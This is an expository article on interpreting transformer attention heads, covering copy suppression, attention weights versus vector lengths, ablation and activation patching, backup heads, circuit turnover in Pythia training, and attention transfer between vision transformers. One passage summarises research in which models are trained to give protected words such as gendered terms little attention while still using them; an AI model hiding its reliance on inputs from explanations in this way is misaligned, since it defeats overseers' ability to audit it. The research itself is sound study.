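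One of the negative heads, head 7 of layer 10, has a wider role than the name task shows. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) examined it on ordinary web text in *Copy Suppression*. If earlier parts of the model already predict a token that has appeared in the text, the head attends to that token and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it makes the model less likely to repeat "love". When they removed everything the head does except this behavior, they kept 76.9% of its effect. Although the head lowers the correct answer's logit in the name task, it improves the model's predictions on ordinary text overall.

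The negative head's map can resemble a name mover's because the name movers make the model predict "Mary", which leads the negative head to attend to "Mary" as well. Maps of other texts might show that the two heads follow different rules, but attention maps alone can't show that one head raises the logit for "Mary" and the other lowers it.

Knowing only what a head's value-output part does isn't enough to tell its function either. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes a negative head in GPT-2 medium that lowers the logit of the repeated name, which helps the model choose the right one. The negative heads in GPT-2 small lower the logit of the correct name. In both models, the heads lower the logit of the name they attend to, and whether this helps depends on which name that is.

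### Attention weight and vector length

A large attention weight can also have little effect. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a token whose vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 to a token whose vector has length 5. The first token looks nine times as important on a heatmap, but it contributes a vector of length 0.09, while the second contributes one of length 0.5, more than five times as long.

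Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring contributions in this way. If α is the attention weight and x is the vector of the token it points to, the contribution has length

‖α·f(x)‖ = α·‖f(x)‖, where f(x) = (x·W_V + b_V)·W_O

and b_V is a constant that some models add to each value. The value-weighted maps that Elhage and colleagues used a year later follow the same idea but take the length before applying W_O, which can stretch or shrink the vector.

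Kobayashi and colleagues compared attention weights and vector lengths in BERT-base on 992 passages from Wikipedia. The start token, the separator token that ends each passage, and punctuation marks received large weights but contributed little. Heads tended to give these tokens the most attention when their vectors were shortest.

| Token | Rank correlation between weight and vector length |
|---|---|
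| Separator | −0.69 |
| Start token | −0.34 |
| Commas and full stops | −0.25 |
| All others | −0.06 |

For most tokens, the attention weight is a reasonable first guide to how much the token contributes. Vector lengths within a head typically differed from their average by about 22%, so an ordinary word with a weight of 0.8 will usually contribute more than one with a weight of 0.1. The exceptions are mainly attention sinks, where comparisons between heads are most likely to go wrong.

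Weighting by length can correct much of this error. In the earlier example, two heads each gave 0.8 of their attention to the same sink and 0.2 to a different token, and the cosine of their rows was 0.94. If the sink's vector has length 0.1 and the other tokens' vectors have length 2, each head's contributions are 0.08 from the sink and 0.4 from the other token. The cosine then falls to 0.0064/(0.0064 + 0.16), or about 0.04. Unlike deleting the sink's column, weighting by length doesn't magnify tiny weights, and it still counts a sink that contributes information.

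However, a vector's length doesn't show its direction. The two heads that attend to "Mary" add vectors of equal length and opposite effect, so their length-weighted maps are still identical. Contributions from two tokens can also cancel, and a long vector may point in a direction that later layers barely use.

### A head whose attention fell while its output grew

The two parts of a head can also change separately during training. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) followed the name task through the checkpoints of three Pythia models. Early in training, all three preferred the repeated name. At step 2,000, Pythia-160M favoured the correct name in only 32% of sentences, even though its predictions on general text were still improving. The same happened in nine PolyPythias runs, where the runs' lowest accuracies averaged 28%.

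In each finished model, Dahiya and Blondin looked for the head that did most to correct this preference. They replaced each head's output with its average and selected the head whose replacement most reduced the logit of the correct name relative to the repeated one. They then followed that head back through training.

| Model | Training step | Attention to the repeated name | Output in the repeated name's direction |
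|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 2,000 | 0.009 | −0.034 |
| | 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.338 |
| | 5,000 | 0.692 | −4.590 |
| | 143,000 | 0.934 | −6.220 |
| Pythia-410M | 2,000 | 0.062 | −0.005 |
| | 3,000 | 0.722 | −0.246 |
| | 143,000 | 0.336 | −2.105 |

The attention figures are the attention weights from the last token to the second occurrence of the repeated name. The last column shows the projection of the head's output onto the direction the model uses to calculate that name's logit. A negative number means the output points in a direction that lowers the logit.

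In Pythia-410M, the head's attention to the name fell by more than half between step 3,000 and the end of training, while the projection grew more than eightfold. The projection per unit of attention went from about −0.34 to −6.3. This ratio is approximate because the head's output also includes information from other tokens. In Pythia-160M, attention at step 3,000 was already close to its final level, but the projection later grew to 4.6 times its earlier size. Someone who compared only this attention weight would conclude that the 410M head had lost much of its role and that the 160M head had almost finished developing.

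The projection measures the head's output, not its effect on the final prediction. Later layers can process that output further, and the model rescales the residual stream before calculating logits. If vectors throughout the model grew during training, the projection could grow without the head's influence growing as much. Replacing the head's output in the finished Pythia-410M reduced the average logit difference from 3.09 to 1.34, so the finished model does rely on the head. Making the same replacement at step 3,000 would show how much the head's influence grew after that step.

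Dahiya and Blondin also compared the effects of similar heads. At step 2,000 of Pythia-160M, they had identified 21 heads that pushed the model towards the repeated name. Replacing the outputs of these heads raised the logit difference by 1.09. They then assembled 200 control sets from other heads in the same layers that were similar to the 21 in attention to the names, output length, output direction and sensitivity to the name they read. Replacing the outputs of a control set changed the difference by between −0.02 and 0.06.

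This suggests that heads can have similar attention patterns, and even share some features of their output, without having the same effect. But a layer of Pythia-160M has only 12 heads, so the closest match may not have been very close. In another, separately trained 160M model, the contrast was much weaker. The selected heads had an effect of 0.319, and the best control set reached 0.316.

### Different maps with the same output

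Different maps also need not mean different functions, because a head outputs a weighted average of its values. Suppose each value is a single number and three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3. A head that gives all its attention to the second token outputs 2. A head that divides its attention equally between the first and third outputs (1 + 3)/2, which is also 2. Later layers receive the same number from both heads, even though the heads attend to entirely different tokens.

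Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, worked out when this can happen. Attention weights are identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely. Let a be one row of attention weights, and let T be the table of vectors f(x), with one row per token. Changing a by ã leaves the output the same if

ã·T = 0

and the new weights still sum to 1 if the entries of ã sum to 0. In the example, ã is (0.5, −1, 0.5).

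If values have length d, these requirements amount to at most d + 1 equations. With more than d + 1 tokens, there are more weights than equations, so infinitely many changes to the row leave the output the same. The new weights can't be negative, but a small enough change keeps them from being so unless nearly all the attention is already on one token. Values in BERT-base have length 64, so the result applies to texts of at least 66 tokens. In a model with a causal mask, it applies only to tokens that can attend to at least 66 tokens.

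Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, pointed out a gap in this proof. The proof shows that other weights would give the same output, but not that the head's queries and keys could produce those weights. With queries and keys of length 64, the scores for a text of 500 tokens can contain at most 64 independent patterns, so the head may be unable to produce many of the alternative maps. Bhardwaj and colleagues concluded that attention weights are more identifiable than Brunner and colleagues had suggested, though still not always unique.

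The result also applies to only one text at a time. If the third value in the example changes from 3 to 5, the first head still outputs 2, but the second now outputs 3. Two heads have the same function only if their outputs also agree on other texts, which the proof doesn't address. It does show that different maps on one long text don't imply different outputs on that text.

Brunner and colleagues proposed effective attention, which subtracts the part of the row a that T turns into zero, since that part can't affect the output. In the example, both rows become (0.14, 0.29, 0.43), which shows that they have the same effect. But the third token now has the largest weight in both rows because its value is the largest, even though the first head ignored it. Effective attention is therefore better for comparing two maps of the same text than for finding which tokens a head used.

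In BERT, effective attention matched ordinary attention on texts of fewer than 64 tokens and diverged from it as texts grew longer. The high attention to the separator token in the middle layers disappeared in effective attention. This agrees with Kobayashi and colleagues' findings, but the two results are not fully independent, because tokens with short vectors tend to receive small effective weights.

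Effective weights can be negative and need not sum to 1. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, proposed a version that does sum to 1. It turns both rows in the example into (0.33, 0.33, 0.33). They also claim to prove that the new weights are never negative, but with the same three values, a row of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) becomes (0.82, 0.33, −0.15). Any two rows with the same output still get the same new weights, so the method can be used to compare maps.

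### Many solutions to a bracket task

Whole models can also solve a task equally well with very different attention. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Transformers Are Uninterpretable with Myopic Methods*, using strings of nested brackets such as "([])". To predict a closing bracket, a model must know which opening bracket is still unmatched, so one might expect a head to attend to that bracket.

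Two heads with different attention patterns can support the same prediction. After "([]", for example, the next closing bracket has to be ")". Suppose "(" has the value (1, 0), "[" has (0, 1) and "]" has (0, −1). A head that attends only to "(" outputs (1, 0). A head that attends equally to all three tokens outputs (1/3, 0), because the values of the square brackets cancel out. Both outputs point in the same direction, so a later layer can predict ")" from either one. With several unmatched brackets, the values would also have to encode how deeply each one is nested.

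Wen and colleagues proved that a layer's attention pattern can be nearly random while the network still solves the task. They also trained small transformers in the usual way and found that models that solved the task well had widely varying attention maps. Two successful models trained from different seeds can therefore lack matching heads without either having failed to learn something.

Brackets are unusually favourable to such cancellation because every closing bracket matches exactly one opening bracket. Natural language rarely has such strict rules, so the result shows that cancellation is possible, but not how often it happens in large language models.

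### Replacing maps with their averages

In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (2022), Hassid, Peng and colleagues tested how much models depend on attention maps that change with the input text. They averaged each head's attention over many texts and used this constant map for every input. They tested two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, keeping the models' weights fixed and training a small classifier on top for each of six tasks.

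Performance fell by 8% on average when every head used a constant map, but usually fell little or not at all when only half of them did. To choose this half, Hassid and colleagues first let each head mix its normal and constant maps, and trained the proportions along with the classifier. They then replaced the heads that relied least on their normal maps. Models that started with better scores lost more when every map was constant.

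The average hides large differences between tasks, as the scores for RoBERTa-base show. "No attention" here means setting all the attention weights to zero.

| Task | Normal maps | Constant maps | No attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging grammar (CoLA) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Recognising paraphrases (MRPC) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Inference (MNLI) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
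| Finding names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

The paper states that no drop exceeded 20%, but the grammar score fell by 34% of its original value. The claim is consistent with that score only if "20%" means 20 percentage points.

The last column shows that some tasks need little attention. On inference, attention raised the score by 0.12 compared with no attention, and constant maps kept only 0.03 of this gain. On finding names, they kept 0.32 of a 0.35 gain. An 8% average drop therefore underestimates how much text-specific attention contributes to the harder tasks.

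These results also give only limited support for the view that different maps can serve the same function. Each constant map is still the head's own typical pattern, and about 90% of these maps in RoBERTa-base mainly linked each token to itself or its neighbours. Hassid and colleagues show that models can tolerate losing much of the variation around that pattern, but they didn't test heads with unrelated patterns. Their classifier could also adapt to the changed model, and Li and colleagues' language model coped much better with fixed maps when it could keep training.

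### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers had earlier debated similar questions about individual predictions. If a classifier labels a film review positive and gives most of its attention to "superb", does that attention explain the label? An explanation is faithful if it identifies what caused the prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. Attention weights are often plausible, so the dispute was about whether they are faithful.

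Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that attention weights often don't explain a model's predictions. They studied text classification, question answering and natural language inference, mainly with a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network, which reads words one after another. Attention weights usually correlated only weakly with gradients, which estimate how much the prediction would change if a word's vector changed slightly. They could also often shuffle the weights, or find very different ones, without changing the prediction much.

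Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that finding new attention weights for each text separately proves little, because a trained model might never produce them. They instead trained whole models to imitate the original model's predictions with different attention. The original model's weights were more useful than the imitators' for guiding a simpler classifier. On some datasets, equal attention to every word worked about as well as learned attention, so those datasets couldn't show whether attention explains a model's predictions.

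Redundancy in the text can also explain part of the original result. Naim and Asher note that a film review may contain several passages that each justify a positive judgement. Moving attention from one to another would leave the prediction unchanged, even if the model uses the passage that receives the attention.

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues showed in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2020) that training can make attention misleading. They penalised models for attending to certain words, such as gendered words when predicting a person's occupation. The models learned to give these words very little attention while still using them. The method worked for BERT as well as for simpler classifiers.

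A later paper, Akula and Zhu's *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022), has little bearing on this dispute despite its title. It tested whether highlighted regions of an image helped people predict an image classifier's behaviour, and did not examine attention weights in language models.

Some of these arguments apply to transformers with many heads, but others need new evidence.

| Argument about single-layer classifiers | Does it apply to multi-head transformers? |
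|---|---|
| Different weights can give the same prediction | Yes. The output of one head can stay the same, or other heads can make up for a change |
| A constructed map may be one the model can't produce | Yes. Bhardwaj and colleagues make a similar point about queries and keys |
| Training can hide reliance on a word | Yes. Pruthi and colleagues also found this in BERT |
| Weights correlate weakly with a word's importance | Not automatically. The correlation has to be measured for each model |

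In later layers, a token's vector also contains information from other tokens, so attention to its position isn't necessarily attention to the word itself, as the Zambia example from Claude Haiku 3.5 showed. Brunner and colleagues found strong mixing between tokens in BERT, although the original word usually remained the largest single contributor to its vector.

The dispute also concerned a narrower question. Jain and Wallace asked which words led to one prediction, whereas someone comparing checkpoints asks what rule a head follows across many texts. A map can partly reveal that rule even if it doesn't show which words led to a prediction. For example, an induction head's map can show prefix matching whether or not that head determines the model's next prediction.

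## Testing function by changing or transplanting attention

A head's attention map and output show what the head did on a text, but not whether the model relied on it. To test this, researchers can remove the head's output, replace it with the same head's output on another text, or give the head a different attention map, and then measure how the model's predictions change.

### Removing a head's output

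Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zeros, while mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over many texts. Suppose a head outputs 4 when the subject of a sentence is singular and 6 when it is plural, and a later layer predicts a plural verb if it receives more than 5. Mean ablation sets the output to 5, which removes the information about number but keeps the output near its usual level. Zero ablation sets the output to 0, far below that level, so the later layer behaves as if every subject were clearly singular.

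A head that outputs 5 on every text carries no information about the text. Replacing its output with zero (zero ablation) could still harm the model, whereas replacing it with its average (mean ablation) would change nothing. Xu and Bali et al. both used zero ablation, so some of the harm they measured could come from losing a constant.

If performance falls when a head is ablated, the model relied on that head's output for the texts tested. The head may have supplied the answer directly, or it may have supplied information that a later head needed to find the answer. If performance stays the same, the model can perform as well without the head when the rest of the model is intact. The head may still have a function that another head duplicates.

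### Swapping activations between texts

Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors". The researcher runs the model on both and stores the second run's activations, then reruns the first prompt with one head's output replaced by its stored output from the second. If the model now assigns "are" a higher probability than "is", that head's output carries enough information about grammatical number to change the verb.

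If the verb doesn't change, the head may still be important for something both prompts share, such as finding the subject. The result can also depend on the direction of the swap. Suppose a later layer predicts "are" if either of two heads signals a plural. Swapping a plural signal into one head of the singular prompt changes the verb, but swapping a singular signal into one head of the plural prompt doesn't, because the other head still signals a plural.

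### Replacing an attention map

A more selective intervention replaces a head's attention map with one from another text or model but leaves the head's value-output part unchanged. The head then uses the new map to average its own values. If the predictions change, the model relies on where this head attends. If they don't, the choice of tokens may not matter on these texts, or the tokens emphasized in the two maps may have similar values.

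A researcher can transplant an attention map from model A into model B only if both models split the text into the same tokens, and must match the models' heads before doing so. If B performs equally well with the map from its matching head in A, the differences between the two maps have little effect on B's performance. But B might perform well with any map in that head, so the researcher must also test a map from an unrelated head in A as a control. If performance falls with the matching head's map, either that map lacks information or B's value vectors don't suit it.

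### How backup heads hide a head's importance

Some heads contribute little while another head is working but take over when that head is removed. Wang, Variengien and colleagues found such heads in GPT-2 small on the name task and called them backup name movers. A backup head in a later layer can respond to the removal because the residual stream it reads normally includes the main head's output.

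Suppose the main head raises the correct name's logit by 2 and the backup head adds nothing. After the main head is removed, the backup head adds 1.5, so the logit falls by only 0.5, a quarter of the main head's contribution.

Negative heads can have a similar effect. Removing a name mover makes the model predict the name less strongly, so the negative heads suppress it less, which partly offsets the drop.

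Removing several heads together can reveal contributions that removing them one at a time misses. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* did this with a 51-million-parameter model trained on short children's stories, with some examples that required recalling a secret code from earlier in the text. Four heads in the first layer attended strongly to the code.

| Heads removed | Accuracy at recalling the code |
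|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| One of the four | 0.60 to 0.83 |
| All four | 0.15 |
| Four others in the same layer | 0.85 |

Ablating the four heads individually lowered accuracy by a total of 0.37, but ablating them together lowered it by 0.69, so their contributions overlap. This doesn't show whether the heads change their behaviour after an ablation, as true backups do, or were doing the same work all along. Comparing the remaining heads' outputs before and after each ablation would distinguish the two.

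Researchers can also remove a head while holding the outputs of all later layers at their original values. This measures the head's direct contribution to the prediction, without compensation by later layers. It also excludes useful information that the head passes to later heads, so it complements ordinary ablation but can't replace it.

Backups are a particular problem when comparing models. If removing a head harms model A but removing its match in model B does not, the two heads may still do the same job, with a backup in B making up for the loss.

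### Changing heads and a lasting algorithm

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, used interventions to follow whole circuits through training. They studied Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters across 300 billion tokens of training. They examined circuits for four tasks: choosing the right name, matching a pronoun to a name, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a range of years with an end year later than the start year.

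They treated attention heads and feed-forward blocks as the parts of a circuit and used gradients to estimate how much each connection between them mattered. They then looked for the smallest set of high-scoring connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when every other connection received its value from an altered prompt. In the name task, for example, the altered prompt has Mary giving the drink instead of John, so the right answer changes.

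Models of different sizes generally learned each task after a similar number of tokens. The heads known to support a task formed at about the same time as the model learned it, or slightly earlier. Name movers, for example, appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens. Some heads later weakened or lost their role while the model continued to perform well. Tigges and colleagues conclude from the name task that different heads can carry out the same algorithm at different points in training. The algorithm for that task was also similar across model sizes.

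How much this shows depends on how one describes the algorithm. The description "find the name that occurs once and copy it" would still fit after many changes in how the model finds the name. The circuit search can also exaggerate how much the circuit's heads change between checkpoints. If two heads are interchangeable, a slight change in their estimated importance could put one in the circuit at one checkpoint and the other at the next, although both still work.

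### A succession of heads for subject-verb agreement

A more recent study followed one of these tasks in finer detail. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, examined Pythia-1B and ten seeds of Pythia-410M on pairs of prompts like the ones about guards and doctors. They measured the agreement gap, G, which is the average of

log(p(verb that fits the first prompt)/p(verb that fits the second prompt))

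where p is the probability the model gives each verb. The gap should be positive on the first prompt and negative on the second. They then defined

necessity = (G₁ − G_mean)/G₁

sufficiency = (G₁ − G_swap)/(G₁ − G₂)

G₁ and G₂ are the gaps on the two prompts. G_mean is the gap on the first prompt after mean ablation of a component, and G_swap is the gap after replacing the component's activation with the one from the second prompt. Necessity is 100% if ablation leaves the model with no preference. Sufficiency is 100% if swapping one component has the same effect as changing the subject.

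In the finished Pythia-1B, G₁ is 3.48 and G₂ is −3.48. Mean ablation of head 7 in layer 13 lowers the gap to 1.15, so the head's necessity is (3.48 − 1.15)/3.48, or 67%. Swapping its output changes the gap to −1.25, so its sufficiency is (3.48 + 1.25)/6.96, or 68%. The right verb is about 32 times as likely as the wrong one at a gap of 3.48 and about 3 times as likely at a gap of 1.15, so the model still tends to choose the right verb without this head, but much less strongly.

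This head was not important at first. The table shows the lower of the necessity and sufficiency scores for each of the three main heads, with layers counted from 0.

| Training step | Layer 15, head 7 | Layer 15, head 2 | Layer 13, head 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49% | 31% | below 4% |
| 5,000 | 51% | 24% | 12% |
| 8,000 | 43% | 18% | 22% |
| 18,000 | 25% | 15% | 41% |
| 50,000 | 9% | 14% | 55% |
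| 143,000 | 4% | 14% | 67% |

The model already chose the right verbs for both prompts in 99% of pairs at step 2,000, and in 95% at the end of training. Accuracy alone would not have shown that a different head had taken over. Many of the feed-forward neurons that helped with agreement also switched from working through the old head to the new one.

None of the 11 models had the same three highest-scoring heads at steps 2,000 and 143,000. However, a change in third place alone is enough to alter the set, and in Pythia-1B the third head scored only 7% at step 2,000 and 6% at the end. The highest-scoring head is a better guide to turnover. It stayed the same in four of the ten Pythia-410M seeds and changed in the other six, including the two with sudden spikes in training loss.

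The new head in Pythia-1B also changed which tokens it got information from. Yao and colleagues repeated the swap one token at a time, changing only what the head read from that token. At step 8,000, nearly all the effect came from the subject. By the end of training, the preposition had about half as much effect as the subject, so some information about the subject's number had reached the preposition's residual stream. An attention map would show that the head attended to "near", but not that "near" now carried information about "guards".

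Only a small part of the head's output matters for this task, which an attention map also would not show. A single direction in the 256-dimensional output had a necessity and sufficiency of about 71%, roughly the same as the whole head. Mean-ablating everything outside that direction slightly increased the agreement gap.

Yao and colleagues also built a small circuit from this head and 18 neurons. It had 78% necessity and 83% sufficiency on prompts like those used to find it, and 73% and 82% on sentences from Wikipedia. They chose some of the neurons by hand and don't claim the circuit is the whole mechanism, but the Wikipedia results make it unlikely that it works only on the original template.

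Further training doesn't always replace heads. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* followed a 124-million-parameter model whose training data switched from one collection of web text to another. The same five heads passed the test for induction attention before the switch and after about 0.5 billion tokens of the new text. The additional training was brief and used similar data, and the test measured only where the heads attended.

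### Training a new model on borrowed maps

The experiments above intervene in one model at a time. In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2024) moved attention maps from one model to another. They used vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. The pre-trained model, called the teacher, had 24 layers of 16 heads and had learned to fill in hidden patches of images.

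The new model, the student, started from random weights and learned to classify images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. In the first method, attention copying, the teacher processed each image at the same time as the student. The student used the teacher's maps in place of its own, but learned all its other weights itself. In the second method, attention distillation, the student computed its own maps and learned to imitate the teacher's by minimising

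L = L_task + λ·Σ H(A_teacher, A_student)

L_task is the classification error, H is the cross-entropy between corresponding rows of the two models' maps, and λ is the weight on imitation. After training, the student runs without the teacher.

| Method | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Training from scratch | 83.0% |
| Copying the teacher's maps | 85.1% |
| Imitating the teacher's maps | 85.7% |
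| Fine-tuning all the teacher's weights | 85.7% |
| Copying maps from an untrained teacher | 72.7% |
| Copying maps averaged over all images | 79.7% |
| Copying maps averaged over the heads of each layer | 82.2% |

Copying the maps gave 78% of the gain from fine-tuning the whole pre-trained model, and training the student to imitate them gave all of it. The last three rows are controls. Maps from an untrained teacher hurt performance, so sparing the student from learning where to attend is not enough. Averaging the maps over images also hurt performance, so much of the benefit comes from how the maps vary from image to image.

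This is the strongest evidence that attention maps carry usable information. The student received only the maps from the teacher, and they improved its performance, whereas a similarity score shows only that two maps agree.

### When attention transfer falls short

The maps helped less when the teacher had learned from different images. With a teacher pre-trained on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, copying reached 83.1% on ImageNet, hardly better than training from scratch, while fine-tuning reached 85.2%. A teacher pre-trained on ImageNet still helped considerably in identifying species in the 2017 iNaturalist photographs, where training from scratch reached 49.7%, copying 69.1% and fine-tuning 75.9%.

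For a smaller model, copying did slightly worse than training from scratch (82.0% against 82.5%), although imitation still helped. The student that matched fine-tuning on ImageNet was less accurate on four harder or altered sets of images.

Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026; not the team behind the RoBERTa comparison), in *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*, found a more serious limit. They tried 20 teachers from 11 model families. Transfer helped with seven families, but with the other four the student did worse than one trained from scratch, by up to 5.1 percentage points.

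The four families have components that the standard student lacks, such as learned multipliers on the output of each layer. When Qin, Yang and colleagues added these components to the student with untrained weights, transfer became beneficial for all four. The components alone lowered accuracy by 2 to 3 points in students trained from scratch. This suggests that an attention map's usefulness depends on the architecture around it.

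However, their experiments don't fully test whether the maps themselves are unusable. When they copy attention, the student receives the teacher's attention parameters instead of its maps, so its maps can still differ because its residual stream differs. In their imitation experiments, the standard students failed to match the teachers' maps in the last three layers, so they may have done badly because they never acquired the right maps. Copying the exact maps, as Li, Tian and colleagues did, would show whether the students can use them.

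### What transfer leaves unknown about each head

Attention transfer shows that a teacher's maps are useful together, but not what any one head does. If someone shuffled the teacher's 16 maps within each layer, using the same order for every image, the student could learn equally well from them because it starts from random weights, so the benefit doesn't depend on which head has which map.

The student also learns its own value-output parts, so it can use an attention map differently from the teacher. Using CKA, Li, Tian and colleagues found that the students' internal vectors were no more similar to the fine-tuned teacher's than a separately trained model's were. CKA can miss some kinds of similarity, but averaging the predictions of the imitating student and the fine-tuned teacher raised accuracy to 86.3%, which also suggests that the two models had not learned the same thing.

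They also copied only the teacher's queries or only its keys and let the student learn the rest. Copying queries gave 85.6%, better than copying the maps themselves, while copying keys gave 84.4%. The student with the teacher's keys performed worse than the one with its queries, even though its maps were more like the teacher's under every method they tried for matching heads.

They also describe how heads can share one job in different ways. Suppose an image has four patches, with values 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 6 in the bottom row, and a layer must compute their average, 3. One layer could use a single head that attends to all four patches equally. A second could use two heads that average the top and bottom rows, giving 1.5 and 4.5, and each pass on half the result, which adds up to 3. A third could do the same with the left and right columns, whose averages are 2 and 4. All three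 layers have the same output, but matching their heads one by one would make them look different.

### Why one random control is not enough

Removing any set of heads might harm performance, so *Spectral Probe-Circuits* compared removing induction heads with removing random heads from the same layers. It measured accuracy on the artificial A-B-A sequences described earlier, where the model is correct if its top prediction for the next token is B.

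The intact Pythia-1B was correct on 4% of the sequences, and removing its 11 strongest induction heads reduced this to 0%. Removing the first random set of heads instead raised accuracy to 36%, while removing each of eight other random sets gave an average of 8%. The estimated difference between removing induction heads and removing random heads is therefore 36 points using the first random set and 8 points using the average of the others.

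The main conclusion still holds, since removing the induction heads gave a lower score than removing any of the nine random sets. But nine sets are too few for a conventional significance test. If all ten sets were equivalent, removing the induction heads would still give the lowest score 1 time in 10. Reaching the 5% level requires at least 19 random sets. The measure is also lopsided, because accuracy can fall by only 4 points but rise by 96. The change in the logit of the correct token would be more informative.

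The controls also have to come from the right layers. The paper tested whether the four heads that recalled the secret code in a model trained from one seed also mattered in a model trained from another. Removing the heads with the same numbers from the second model lowered its accuracy from 0.53 to 0.25, and the paper concluded that both models use these four heads.

Head numbers are arbitrary between separately trained models, so this would be an unlikely coincidence. Even if each model had exactly four such heads among the 16 in its first layer, the chance of all four numbers matching would be 1 in 1,820. A more likely explanation is that removing almost any four first-layer heads harms the second model. The published control can't rule this out because it removed heads from layers 6 and 7 instead.

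### A procedure for comparing heads

These results suggest the following procedure for testing whether heads in two models have the same function.

1. Choose the behaviour to test and collect texts on which either model's heads attend strongly. Use half the texts to match heads and keep the other half for testing.
2. Match the heads. Between checkpoints, start with the same layer and number, but also check whether another head has taken over. Between independently trained models, compare best matches with one-to-one assignment and include neighbouring layers.
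3. Score the matched maps on the test texts, with and without attention sinks. Compare the scores with those of shuffled heads and untrained models.
4. Compare what the heads pass on. Internal vectors have different coordinates in independently trained models, so measure how each head changes the logits of the same set of tokens.
5. Intervene in both models, using the same prompts and the same measure. Apply mean ablation and swap activations between paired prompts in both directions. Test heads singly and in groups, and compare the results with at least 19 random sets from the same layers.

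The table gives the likeliest interpretation of some possible results.

| Maps | Effect on logits | Effect of ablation | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Similar | Similar in both models | Same function on these texts |
| Similar | Opposite | Any | Same tokens, different use |
| Similar | Similar | Large in only one model | Possible backup heads in the other |
| Different | Similar | Similar in both models | Same result by different routes |

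Testing whether a change in data or architecture affects heads requires several training runs of each kind of model, to tell whether the difference between the two kinds is larger than the usual difference between seeds. In Pythia-410M, for example, the leading head for agreement varied between seeds.
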